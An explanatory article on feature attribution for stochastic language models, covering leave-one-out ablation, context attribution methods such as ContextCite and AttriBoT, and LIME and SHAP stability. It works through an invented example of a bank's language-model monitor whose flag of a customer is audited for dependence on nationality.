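# Feature attribution for stochastic models: what leave-one-out tests can show when outputs vary between runs

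## Removing an input and running the model again

Feature attribution scores each part of a model's input by how much it influenced the output. Researchers and auditors use it to find out which document an answer is based on, or whether a decision depended on something it shouldn't have. The simplest method is to remove one part of the input, run the model again and see what changes. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, any change is due to the removal. Language models often give different outputs for the same input, so a change may have nothing to do with the removal.

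In an invented example, a bank uses a language model as a monitor, a system that scores or flags people, prompts or activity for review. The monitor reads a file with five items about one customer: nationality (Lebanese), occupation (importer of car parts), last month's transfers, foreign travel over the past year, and a branch clerk's note mentioning that the customer showed a Lebanese passport. The monitor replies with one word, FLAG or CLEAR. It replied FLAG, and an auditor wants to know whether the customer's nationality caused that reply.

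Each of the five items is a feature, meaning a part of the input that someone can remove or change separately. The auditor chooses the unit and could instead use single words or whole documents. (Researchers who look inside a model also use "feature" for patterns of neuron activity, which are internal features.) Feature ablation means removing, masking or replacing one or more features to see what changes. Leave-one-out (LOO) ablation removes one feature at a time and keeps the others, which here gives five shortened files to compare with the full one.

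*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing explanation methods all simulate the removal of features, but differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they examine and how they turn the results into scores. The paper traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If two situations are alike in every respect but one, and an effect occurs in only one of them, that difference is the cause or part of the cause. Two runs of a language model on files that differ only in the nationality line never meet this condition, because their random draws also differ.

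### The leave-one-out effect

A stochastic model is one that can give different outputs to the same input, and rerun variation is the difference between outputs when someone runs an identical input again. For such a model the natural thing to compare is the expected output, the average over very many runs. Write Y for the output, x for the full input and x₋ᵢ for the input without feature i. The LOO effect of feature i is then

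Δᵢ = E[Y | x] − E[Y | x₋ᵢ]

If a FLAG counts as 1 and a CLEAR as 0, the expected output is the probability of a flag. If the monitor flags the full file 62% of the time and the file without nationality 50% of the time, the leave-one-out effect of nationality is 0.12.

Since an expectation can't be observed directly, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, estimate it by averaging several outputs under each condition, then subtract the averages. They first convert free-text outputs into numbers, for instance by measuring their similarity to the answer the model gives to the full prompt. The choice of number also affects the result, because removing an input could change a monitor's written reasons a good deal without changing its flag rate.

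### Deleting, masking and swapping

The formula doesn't specify what "without" means. If the auditor deletes the nationality line, they learn how the monitor treats a file with four items, which might be unusual, and the missing line might itself look suspicious. Masking keeps the line but hides its content, for example with the word "redacted", so the auditor learns how the monitor treats a customer whose nationality someone has withheld. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) instead masks text inside the model by lowering the attention scores through which the model draws on it, so the text can be partly absent. The paper notes that researchers have no agreed way of doing this.

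Swapping "Lebanese" for "Danish" keeps the file complete and natural, but the result measures the effect of "Lebanese" relative to "Danish". A tutorial for Captum, a software library for explaining models, shows why the choice of replacement matters. Its prompt describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and the model completes a list of his interests. By default, Captum deletes each detail, but deleting the name leaves the sentence without a subject. The tutorial then swaps in other details, such as Seattle for Palm Coast. Compared with Seattle, Palm Coast made "playing golf" more likely and "hiking" less likely. The result might differ with another city, so the tutorial then draws replacements from a list and averages over them.

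Averaging is difficult too, because an auditor who swaps in nationalities regardless of the other items will produce inconsistent files, such as a Danish citizen with a Lebanese passport, while one who draws only nationalities that fit the rest of the file will hardly ever test anything but Lebanese. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two methods agree only when the features are statistically independent, which the items in a case file rarely are. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a score means little unless its author also reports what "absent" meant and what served as the comparison. For an audit of discrimination, a swap is usually the better choice, since the concern is that the bank treats a Lebanese customer worse than an otherwise identical Danish one.

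### Necessary and sufficient features

"Did the nationality cause the flag?" can mean at least two things. A feature is necessary if changing it changes the output, and sufficient if keeping it while removing the others preserves the output. LOO tests whether a feature is necessary when everything else stays in place, but a feature can meet one of these definitions and fall far short of the other.

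Suppose first that the monitor flags a customer only when the nationality is foreign and the transfers are large. Removing either item changes the probability of a flag from 1 to 0, so each has an LOO effect of 1. Naudot and colleagues use a similar two-feature case to show that LOO scores need not add up, since the effects sum to 2 although the output is only 1 higher with both items than with neither. LOO scores are therefore not shares of blame, and scores of 1 for nationality and 1 for transfers do not mean that each contributed half.

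LOO gives two features scores of about zero when either one is enough to produce the output. The Captum tutorial describes a hypothetical model that predicts golf for anyone who is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast. For a lawyer in Palm Coast, removing one detail leaves the prediction unchanged because the other still supports it, though removing both may change it. The bank's file contains such a pair. When the auditor deletes the nationality line, the clerk's note about the Lebanese passport remains, and the monitor may flag the customer exactly as before. An auditor who then concludes that the monitor does not rely on nationality has made a serious error.

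The auditor can fix this by treating the line and the remark in the note as one feature and removing them together, as the tutorial does with city and state. To test sufficiency, the auditor would keep every mention of nationality and remove everything else. With a stochastic monitor, necessity and sufficiency are both matters of degree. Necessity is how far the flag probability falls when the nationality is removed, and sufficiency is how much of the original probability remains when only the nationality is kept.

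### How a language model draws its answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, roughly 3.5 English characters according to Anthropic's *Glossary* for Claude developers. At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to them. If the monitor writes out its reasons before its verdict, an early draw changes the probabilities of all later tokens, including those in the verdict.

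Temperature controls how random this draw is. According to the programming site Real Python, the software divides every logit by the temperature T before applying softmax, so a token with logit z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). The lower the temperature, the more the probability concentrates on the most likely token.

Temperature can change the result of an audit considerably. Suppose FLAG and CLEAR are the only likely tokens, FLAG's logit is 0.5 higher on the full file, and the two tie when the nationality is removed. At a temperature of 1, the flag probabilities are 0.62 and 0.50, the figures used above. At 0.2 they are 0.92 and 0.50, so the LOO effect grows from 0.12 to 0.42 even though the model is the same. Lowering the temperature can also shrink the effect. If removing the nationality cuts FLAG's lead from 2.0 to 0.5, the effect is 0.26 at a temperature of 1, but at a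 temperature close to zero the monitor flags both files nearly every time and the effect nearly disappears. The auditor should therefore test at the temperature the bank uses.

Auditors often can't turn the temperature down. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), a log of changes for developers, lists Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 as models that return an error when a request sets a temperature other than the default. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user reported a similar error and wrote that the model accepts only a temperature of 1. With models like these, the auditor can't turn the randomness off and has to measure it.

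### Why one run of each proves little

Suppose that the nationality makes no difference, and that the monitor flags this customer with probability 0.5 whether the line is there or not. The auditor runs the monitor once on each version of the file. The four possible results (two flags, two clears, or one of each in either order) are equally likely, so half the time the auditor sees a difference that removing the line did not cause.

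In practice the auditor is in a slightly worse position, because the audit began with a file that had already been flagged. When the auditor removes the nationality and runs the model again, the file comes back clear half the time. The unchanged file would come back clear just as often, so a clear result without the nationality doesn't show that the nationality caused the flag.

A single pair of runs can also miss a large effect. If removing the nationality lowers the probability of a flag from 0.9 to 0.4, both runs will still end in a flag 36% of the time and both will clear 6% of the time, so a single pair would show no change in 42% of audits.

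For a yes-or-no output, the auditor can run the file many times with the input and many times without it, then compare the flag rates. With 100 runs each, rates of 62% and 50% differ by 12 points, with a 95% margin of about 14 points either way, so there may be no effect. With 1,000 runs each and the same rates, the margin is about 4 points and the effect is clear. The original flag should not be counted among the runs of the full file, because the auditor picked the file for that flag.

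Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) extend the same idea to free text in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They sample equal numbers of answers to the original and edited prompts. They measure how similar the original answers are to one another and to the answers from the edited prompt, then compute how much the two sets of similarities differ. If the edit had no effect, it should not matter which answer came from which prompt, so they pool all the answers, shuffle them into two arbitrary groups many times and repeat the calculation. The p-value is approximately the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. A small p-value is evidence of an effect, but a large one means only that the test detected no shift in meaning by the chosen measure of similarity, and the test may miss a real shift when there are few samples.

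### Four sources of variation

Sampling is the most obvious reason two runs differ, but there are others, and an auditor who deals with one may still have to deal with the rest.

1. Sampling: the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. More runs reduce the error this causes in an average.
2. Arithmetic and serving: the computation behind the probabilities can itself come out slightly differently from one request to the next. Anthropic warns that even at temperature 0 identical inputs may produce different outputs, for reasons that a later section takes up.
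3. The explanation method: some methods make random choices of their own, so their scores can change even when the model is perfectly steady. Liaw and colleagues, for example, save on model runs by estimating all LOO values from random projections, with a guarantee that holds with probability 0.99.
4. Replacement of the model: the bank may retrain its monitor, or the supplier may update or withdraw it. Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3.5 on 19 February 2026, after which ordinary requests to it returned an error, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) set the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 30 November.

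Repeating the runs does not correct for the model being replaced between them. If the auditor ran the full file in January and the shortened one in March, on a newer model, the difference in outputs could come from the missing input or the new model. A thousand runs of each file would measure the combined effect more precisely but would not separate the two. Running both files in the same period, in alternating order, avoids most of this problem.

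### One decision or an average over many

The auditor is asking about one customer, while a regulator might ask whether nationality raises the flag rate across all the bank's customers. Covert and colleagues call an explanation of a single prediction local and an explanation of a model's behaviour over a whole dataset global. Evidence for one kind of explanation can be useless for the other.

Running 1,000 case files once with the nationality and once without would estimate the average effect to within about 4 points, even if every flag were a coin toss. That is precise enough to detect a general bias of 10 points. But the evidence for any single customer is still one pair of runs, with the weaknesses described above. The average also doesn't show how the effect varies between customers. An average effect of 3 points might mean that every customer's flag probability rose by 3 points, or that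 30 customers went from a certain clear to a certain flag and nobody else was affected. If the nationality raises the probability for half the customers and lowers it by as much for the others, the average is zero. A thousand reruns of one file give a precise result, but only for that customer.

Even a precise result for one file doesn't answer the auditor's original question, which was whether this particular flag depended on the nationality. In the earlier example, the probability of a flag was 0.62 with the nationality and 0.50 without it. Suppose the auditor could replay 100 runs with the same random draws but without the nationality. Of the 62 flags, at least 12 would disappear, since only 50 flags remain. As many as 50 could disappear, if all 38 runs that had ended in a clear now ended in a flag. So the chance that this particular flag depended on the nationality is anywhere between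 19% and 81%, and no number of ordinary reruns will narrow that range. The auditor can defend the claim that, with this model at these settings, removing the nationality lowers this customer's chance of a flag by 12 percentage points.

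## Context attribution by scoring a fixed answer

Comparing flag rates takes hundreds of runs because each run produces only one random draw. An auditor who can see the model's token probabilities can instead keep the answer the model has already given and compute its probability with the full prompt and again with one part removed. This computation draws no tokens, so sampling noise can't affect the comparison.

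To score a finished answer, the auditor runs the prompt and the answer through the model together in a single pass, which gives the probability of each answer token given all the text before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer.

Researchers have used this mostly to trace answers to documents in the prompt. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) named this task context attribution in *ContextCite*. They divide the documents into sources, usually sentences, and look for the ones that caused a statement, which may differ from the ones that support it. For example, if a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence caused the statement but doesn't support it.

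Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the leave-one-out score of source sᵢ as

τᵢ = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C∖{sᵢ})

where R is the response, Q the question and C the full set of sources. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that removing the source halves the probability of the response, and a score of 2.3 means that it cuts the probability to a tenth. If the bank's monitor replies with the single token FLAG, at a probability of 0.62 with the nationality line and 0.50 without it, the line scores 0.22. Two passes give both probabilities directly, apart from small numerical differences in the computation.

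### The cost, and AttriBoT's shortcuts

Scoring every source takes one pass per source plus one for the full context. Liu and colleagues' sample from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, averages 41 sentences per question, so each question takes about 42 passes. Every pass processes nearly the whole context, so doubling the number of sentences roughly quadruples the computation. Liu and colleagues tested AttriBoT, a set of shortcuts for reducing that computation, mainly on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

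Caching is the safest shortcut. Because a language model processes text from left to right, removing the twentieth sentence doesn't change its internal results for the first nineteen, so the software can store and reuse those results. This halves the work in theory, but Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.6 times, with almost the same scores.

Hierarchical attribution scores whole paragraphs first. In a document of ten paragraphs, it might keep the two with the highest scores and then score only the sentences in those. This relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

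A third shortcut is to have a smaller model from the same family score the large model's answer. Sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. The small model can also just shortlist sentences for the large model to score. When the 8-billion-parameter model shortlisted ten sentences, they included 85% of the sentences with unusually high scores under the large model. Small models from a different family did somewhat worse.

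Together the shortcuts can make attribution more than 300 times faster, so that it takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the answer. They are probably good enough for someone checking which paragraph an answer came from. An auditor should be more careful with the smaller model, because a bias that exists only in the large model won't show up in the small one's scores, even if the average correlation is high.

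### Fewer runs with a guarantee

The sketching algorithm of Liaw and colleagues comes with a mathematical guarantee, whereas AttriBoT's accuracy figures come from tests on particular datasets. The algorithm gives each source a weight between 0 (fully present) and 1 (fully masked), and treats the log-probability of the fixed answer as a smooth function of all the weights. A source's LOO value is this function's value when that source's weight is 1 and all other weights are 0.

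A Taylor series expresses this value through the function's derivatives at the full prompt. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, gives the first derivatives for all sources at once. There are too many higher derivatives to compute, so the algorithm estimates their contribution by shifting all the weights together in random directions. It then computes exact values for the sources whose estimates look least reliable.

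The method guarantees, with high probability, that every LOO value is accurate to within an error proportional to ε. It needs a number of model evaluations proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, regardless of how many sources there are. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method with the same kind of access to the model can reduce that number by more than a constant factor.

The accuracy guarantee needs an assumption called stability. If T⁽ʳ⁾ stands for the Taylor coefficients of order r, their overall size must satisfy

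‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B)/Bʳ for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1

where α(B) does not grow with the length of the context. Higher-order effects, including interactions among many sources, therefore have to fade quickly. Whether they do depends on the model and on how the software masks text. The algorithm also needs gradients, so it is no use to an auditor who can only send prompts and read replies.

With the constants in the proof, the algorithm needs about 50,000 evaluations to reach ε = 1/64 with a 99% chance of success. If a prompt has fewer sources than that, the algorithm computes every value directly. Far fewer evaluations may be enough in practice, but the evidence so far is one small experiment, in which Llama-3.2-1B answered a question from twelve short passages, only one of which contained the answer. The estimated coefficients shrank over the four orders that the team measured, as stability requires.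 The team describes the experiment as a proof of concept and notes that with twelve passages, removing each one in turn may be faster.

### ContextCite's random removals

ContextCite removes many sources at once by drawing random subsets, keeping each source with probability one half. For each subset, it computes the probability p of the original answer and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), which, unlike a probability, can take any value. It then fits a linear model that predicts this number from which sources were present. Each source's weight in the model is its attribution score.

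In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored 98 sentences with only 32 random removals. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 observations, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero by penalising their total size. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The method can also score a single sentence of the answer while holding the earlier part fixed.

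Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with two small models. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell when they removed the top-ranked sources, and how well the scores predicted the effect of random removals. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat LOO and the other methods they tried. Liu and colleagues instead measured how well each method finds the sources with exceptionally high LOO scores. On this measure, AttriBoT did as well as ContextCite with far less computation. These results don't show which method is better. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that measures based on likelihood tend to favour methods that work in the same way as the measure.

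### Two passages with the same answer

Exact probabilities do not solve the problem of redundancy, which arose with the nationality line and the clerk's note. Suppose two passages each contain the answer to a question. The answer has a probability of 0.90 with both passages in the prompt, 0.88 with either one alone, and 0.05 with neither.

| Passages kept | Probability of the answer | Fall in log-probability | Probability predicted by a linear fit |
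|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | – | 0.97 |
| Either one | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 2.89 | 0.15 |

Each passage has a LOO score of log(0.90/0.88), or about 0.02, while removing both gives a score of log(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. The sketching algorithm would give the same misleading LOO scores with less computation, because it is designed to reproduce them.

Redundancy can also make hierarchical attribution fail. If the two passages are in different paragraphs, each paragraph scores 0.02 and the software may discard both in the first round. If they are in the same paragraph, the paragraph scores 2.9 and is kept, but then each sentence scores 0.02. The correlation of 0.97 on HotpotQA is weak evidence against this problem, because those questions need different facts from different pages and exact duplicates are probably rare.

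ContextCite does better here, since a quarter of its random removals take out both passages. A linear fit to the four possible combinations gives each passage a weight of about 2.6 on the transformed scale, before LASSO shrinks it, so both correctly appear important. But a linear model can't represent the fact that either passage is enough, so it predicts that removing one lowers the answer's probability to 0.69, when in fact the probability barely changes. Additional copies make the problem harder. With five copies of the answer, only one random removal in 32 takes out all of them, and a run of 32 removals may well not include one that does.

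Removing duplicates together works only when the auditor already suspects that they are duplicates. Testing every pair of sources would find two duplicates, but 41 sentences make 820 pairs. Shapley values, which average a source's effect over many combinations of the others, are another option but have their own problems.

### When the model already knows the answer

A passage can also duplicate something the model learned in training, and no edit to the prompt removes that. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether attribution scores can show if a model took a claim from its passages or from memory. To label the claims, they found a value, typically a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the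 false value and from memory if it repeated the original. They set aside unclear cases.

Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The team then computed each method's AUROC, which here is the probability that the method's scores correctly order one random claim from memory and one from the passages. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect method 1. LOO got between 0.541 and 0.667. ContextCite, which the team ran on only one model with 64 removals per claim, got 0.507, no better than chance.

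Abbas and colleagues think the reason is that deletion and substitution test different things. Swapping the date creates a conflict between the passage and the date the model learned in training. If they delete the passage instead, nothing contradicts the original date, and the model can still produce it from another passage or from its training. The probability then falls only a little, wherever the claim came from.

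This explanation fits the redundancy example, but the figures need some care. The highest LOO result, 0.667, comes from a model with six claims from memory, and the model on which ContextCite failed had 35. The test also sorts claims by origin, which LOO was not designed to do, and gives little evidence about whether LOO can distinguish a used passage from an unused one. Even the better methods had trouble. Comparing the model's probabilities at the disputed value with and without passages gave an average AUROC of about 0.79, but this mostly reflects what the model can produce without the passages. One model could produce 220 of the values that way, but it still followed the altered passage for 191 of them.

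Trinh and colleagues changed what three models knew by fine-tuning them on cybersecurity documents. They then asked the models questions with six passages each, three from those documents and three from documents the models had not seen. Agreement between each method's rankings of the passages before and after fine-tuning was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. The scores from ContextCite and AttriBoT tended to fall after fine-tuning, and neither method distinguished the two kinds of passage better than chance.

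Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model has learned the same fact. But if the answer stays the same without the passage, the passage was not necessary, and a score near zero is correct for some purposes. An auditor who wants to know whether the nationality line changed the outcome needs that score. A reader who wants to check an answer against its source needs a different measure, because a low score could lead them to overlook the best evidence in the file.

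Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, measured performance on that second task. They trained a linear predictor to estimate LOO scores from attention weights, which reflect how strongly the model draws on each part of the text. On 20 of 24 models, the predictor's top choice matched evidence marked by people more often than LOO's did, even though the predictor had learned only from LOO scores. The two performed about equally when removing a single passage could change the decision. LOO did worse than the predictor on documents with duplicate evidence and on questions that the model answered without relying on the document.

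### When the provider returns only text

Many companies offer their models through services that return text without probabilities. A service that lists only the few most likely tokens may not help either, because removing part of the context can make the original answer so unlikely that its tokens drop off the list.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a method for such cases. The model writes a new answer after each removal, and a function called a scalarizer turns that answer into a number, usually its similarity to the original answer. One scalarizer compares numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. Another uses a second language model to compute how probable the original answer would be given the new one, and a third estimates whether one text logically implies the other. The LOO score is the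 fall in this number.

The choice of scalarizer affects how sources are ranked. On news summaries from one small model, two scalarizers based on similarity of meaning ranked the sources almost alike, with a correlation of 0.91. Rankings from the text-based scalarizers correlated less well, at 0.43 to 0.58, with rankings based on the model's real probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using probabilities when they are available. People's judgments of faithfulness are evidently unreliable, since 57% of participants in their user study thought explanations from a text-based scalarizer were more faithful to the model, while 35% chose explanations based on probabilities.

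Sampling noise returns when the model generates new answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoided it by having the model always choose the most likely token, and for two of their models they also fixed the random seed, the number that determines the random draws. If the provider allows neither, an auditor has to average over repeated runs, as in the previous section. Always choosing the most likely token can also hide a real effect, as a temperature close to zero did for the bank's monitor.

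### One answer out of many

A score for a fixed answer applies only to that answer, which was itself drawn at random. Suppose the bank's monitor gives a short reason with each flag. With the nationality line in the file, it writes "FLAG: foreign national, large transfers" 40% of the time, "FLAG: large transfers" 22% of the time and CLEAR the rest of the time. Without the line, it writes the first flag 2% of the time and the second 48% of the time. The flag rate falls from 62% to 50%, as before.

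If the auditor received the first answer, the nationality line scores log(0.40/0.02), or 3.0, which looks like overwhelming influence. If the auditor received the second, the line scores log(0.22/0.48), or −0.78, and seems to have made the flag less likely. Both scores are exact, but neither shows that the line raises the chance of a flag by 12 points, because removing it mostly changes the reason the monitor gives.

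Scoring only the word FLAG may not help if the monitor writes its reasons first. Those reasons stay in place when the auditor removes the nationality line, so the words "foreign national" still appear just before the verdict, and the probability of FLAG may hardly change.

The auditor could draw many answers and score each one, which shows how much the scores depend on the draw but multiplies the computation. Some methods, such as GiLOT, compare the whole distribution of possible answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues distinguish GiLOT from their own work, which explains one particular output. The problem disappears if the monitor's entire output is either FLAG or CLEAR. The probability of one then determines the probability of the other, and two passes through the model, one with the nationality line and one without, give the line's exact effect on the flag rate for that customer.

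## LIME and Shapley explanations that change when recomputed

Leave-one-out ablation overlooks duplicate features because it removes only one of them at a time. LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, change or remove features in many combinations. There are usually too many combinations to try them all, so the software picks some at random. A second run can give a different explanation even if the model always gives the same output for the same input.

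### How LIME works

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates a complicated model with a simple linear one that only has to be accurate for inputs close to the one it is explaining. Suppose the bank also has a conventional model that computes a risk score from numbers such as a customer's age, income and monthly transfers. LIME explains one customer's score in four steps.

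1. It makes, say, 1,000 altered copies of the customer's record by changing the numbers at random.
2. It runs the risk model on every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original record.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted results, usually keeping only a few features.

If f is the risk model, g the linear model and π(z) the weight of copy z, the fit minimises the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies. The coefficients of g are the explanation. ContextCite uses random removals in much the same way, but without weighting them by distance.

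Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, tested how much these explanations vary. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, in this case 500, to tell malignant from benign breast tumours using 30 measurements. It was right on about 95% of new cases. Without changing the forest, they had LIME explain its prediction for one case 100 times. Each explanation used 1,000 new copies and listed five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between explanations.

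The trained forest always gives the same prediction for the same measurements, so all of this variation came from LIME's random copies. LIME often chooses features with LASSO, which adds them one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with the model's output. When two features are nearly tied, the order in which they are added depends on the random copies. Zhou and colleagues showed this with an exactly linear formula that gave three features weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.7. With 1,000 random points, LASSO put the second and third features in the wrong order about 20% of the time.

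More copies reduce the noise. S-LIME, the team's modified version of LIME, checks at each step whether the leading feature is far enough ahead of the runner-up. If not, it estimates how many copies it needs:

n′ = n × (z required / z observed)²

Here n is the current number of copies and z measures the lead relative to its sampling error. If 1,000 copies give a z of 1.0 and the test requires 1.645, S-LIME needs about 2,700 copies. In 20 repeats on a breast-cancer case, with a limit of 10,000 copies, S-LIME always chose the same first four features in the same order, and only the fifth varied.

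Models with more inputs need more copies. For a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs, two runs of ordinary LIME named the same top feature only 37% of the time for one patient and 31% for another. S-LIME, which used up to 100,000 copies, always named the same one. But computing time grows in proportion to the number of copies, as *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) found with an image classifier. A limit of 20 seconds allowed about 100 copies, and three runs at that limit gave noticeably different explanations of the same photograph of a dog. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes about four times as long.

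### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply it to a model, one starts with none of the features present, adds them one at a time and records how much the output changes with each addition. A feature's contribution depends on which features are already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

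φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n features. P is the set of features that come before feature i in a given order, and v(P) is the output when only those features are present.

Take a file with only two items, the customer's nationality and last month's transfers. The bank's monitor flags the empty file 10% of the time, the file with only the nationality 30%, the file with only the transfers 50% and the full file 62%.

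| Order of adding | Nationality contributes | Transfers contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality first | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Transfers first | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The two Shapley values add up to 0.52, which is the difference between the full file and the empty one. A LOO score is what a feature contributes when it is added last, and the two LOO scores, 0.12 and 0.32, add up to only 0.44.

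Shapley values handle duplicates better than LOO does. If the monitor never flags an empty file but either item alone guarantees a flag, each item has a Shapley value of 0.5 and a LOO score of 0. If a flag requires both items, each still has a Shapley value of 0.5, but its LOO score is 1. Because the Shapley value is the same in both cases, the auditor still needs LOO to tell a customer whether the flag would disappear without the nationality.

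### SHAP and its background data

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the model's output for every subset of the features. Five features have 32 subsets and 20 have over a million, so SHAP, the usual software for this, estimates the values. Its KernelSHAP version samples the subsets and replaces each absent feature with values from other records, known as the background data. Both the sampled subsets and the background data can change from run to run.

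Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model fixed and recomputed explanations five times, each time with 100 different background records. In one example, a model predicts with high confidence that a loan applicant is a bad risk. In one run, the main reasons are the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In the next, they are savings, the state of the applicant's current account and credit history. An applicant who wanted to improve their chances would get quite different advice from the two runs.

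How much the explanations change between runs depends on the data. On a set of 45,000 credit records, a neural network's most important feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. For the same type of network on two much smaller datasets, the feature that was most important on average came first in 96–97% of runs. Each credit record has only ten features, so KernelSHAP could try essentially every subset, and the differences probably came from the background records.

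Some features had nearly equal scores, so small changes were enough to reorder them when the explanations were recomputed. The distance between the two lists of scores, a common measure, still suggested that the explanations were stable. Since people usually read these explanations as rankings, I think measuring the distance is less useful here than comparing the rankings.

Hwang and colleagues found that explanations varied much less between runs when the random background records were replaced with 100 representative points found by clustering. On the larger credit dataset, however, the top three features often differed from those obtained with the full training data as background, so an auditor who saw the same ranking five times might trust it too much.

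### When the model is random too

In these experiments the trained model was fixed and only the explanation method was random. With a language model, even an exact calculation that uses every subset can change from one run to the next. Naudot and colleagues examined what this does to three properties, or axioms, that make Shapley values attractive:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none.
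- Symmetry: two features that make the same contribution to every subset get the same score.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the output gets a score of zero.

Efficiency fails if the software runs the model again each time it needs the output for a subset. For the two-item file, with N for nationality and T for transfers, the scores are

φ(N) = ½[v(N) − v(∅)] + ½[v(N,T) − v(T)]

φ(T) = ½[v(T) − v(∅)] + ½[v(N,T) − v(N)]

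When the scores are added, v(T) should cancel, because it has a minus sign in one line and a plus sign in the other. Suppose the monitor always flags the full file and always clears both the empty file and the one with only the nationality, but clears the file with only the transfers during the first calculation and flags it during the second. The scores are 0.5 for nationality and 1 for transfers, which add up to 1.5, although the values for the full and empty files differ by only 1.

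Naudot and colleagues count symmetry and the null-player property as satisfied, but only in a conditional form. For the null-player property, the condition is that a feature scores zero if all its measured contributions are zero. When outputs are random, a feature that has no effect on the flag probability will often have nonzero measured contributions, so it may get a nonzero score.

They propose caching. The software runs the model once for each subset, stores the output and reuses it wherever the formula needs it. The outputs then behave like those of a deterministic model, and all three axioms hold for them. Caching also saves time, since with ten features it reduces the number of runs from 10,240 to 1,024.

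The Shapley values are exact only for the stored outputs. If the stored output for the transfers-only file is CLEAR, nationality and transfers each score 0.5. If it is FLAG, nationality scores 0 and transfers score 1. Both pairs add up to 1, as they should. But the monitor flags that file half the time, so emptying the cache and recomputing could easily change nationality's score from 0.5 to 0.

Naudot and colleagues also compared the methods on a language model that guessed a disease from four to ten symptoms. The cached scores stayed close to the uncached Shapley scores as the number of symptoms changed, while the LOO scores fluctuated. This is weak evidence that caching is accurate, because the uncached scores used as the standard were themselves calculated from random outputs.

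### One stored output or an average of many

With one stored output per subset, the score for nationality can only be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so it can never equal 0.16, the value based on the flag probabilities. Under those probabilities, a single cached score has a standard deviation of about 0.44, nearly three times the value the auditor is trying to measure.

Averaging reduces this error. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, studied a similar problem, in which hospitals or other data owners contribute random samples of their records and each new set of samples changes what every owner's data is worth. Each set of samples has its own exact Shapley values. If one averages the values from m independent sets, the variance of the average is

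Var(average) = Var(φ)/m

For the two-item file, 100 independent sets of cached outputs take 400 runs of the monitor and reduce the standard deviation to about 0.044. The 95% margin of error for the nationality estimate would then be about ±0.09, or about ±0.03 with 1,000 sets.

Naudot and colleagues warn that averaging does not restore efficiency. This is true if the software draws new outputs each time a subset comes up, although the discrepancy shrinks as the averages become more precise. If the software stores each subset's average and reuses it, efficiency also holds. The Shapley formula only adds, subtracts and multiplies by fixed weights, so explaining the stored averages gives the same scores as averaging 100 cached explanations of the same outputs. Keeping the 100 explanations separate also shows how much they vary.

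Costs often limit how many outputs an experiment can generate. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) describes a way to divide credit among eight product reviews that a language model has summarised. The experiment used one summary for each of the 255 non-empty subsets, had a model score each summary four times and stored the average. Averaging reduces the noise in the scoring but not in the writing, since another summary of the same reviews might have been better or worse. The experiment judged faster methods against "exact" Shapley values, which are therefore exact only for those 255 summaries. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but I'd want several summaries per subset before paying reviewers based on the scores.

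### Retrained models

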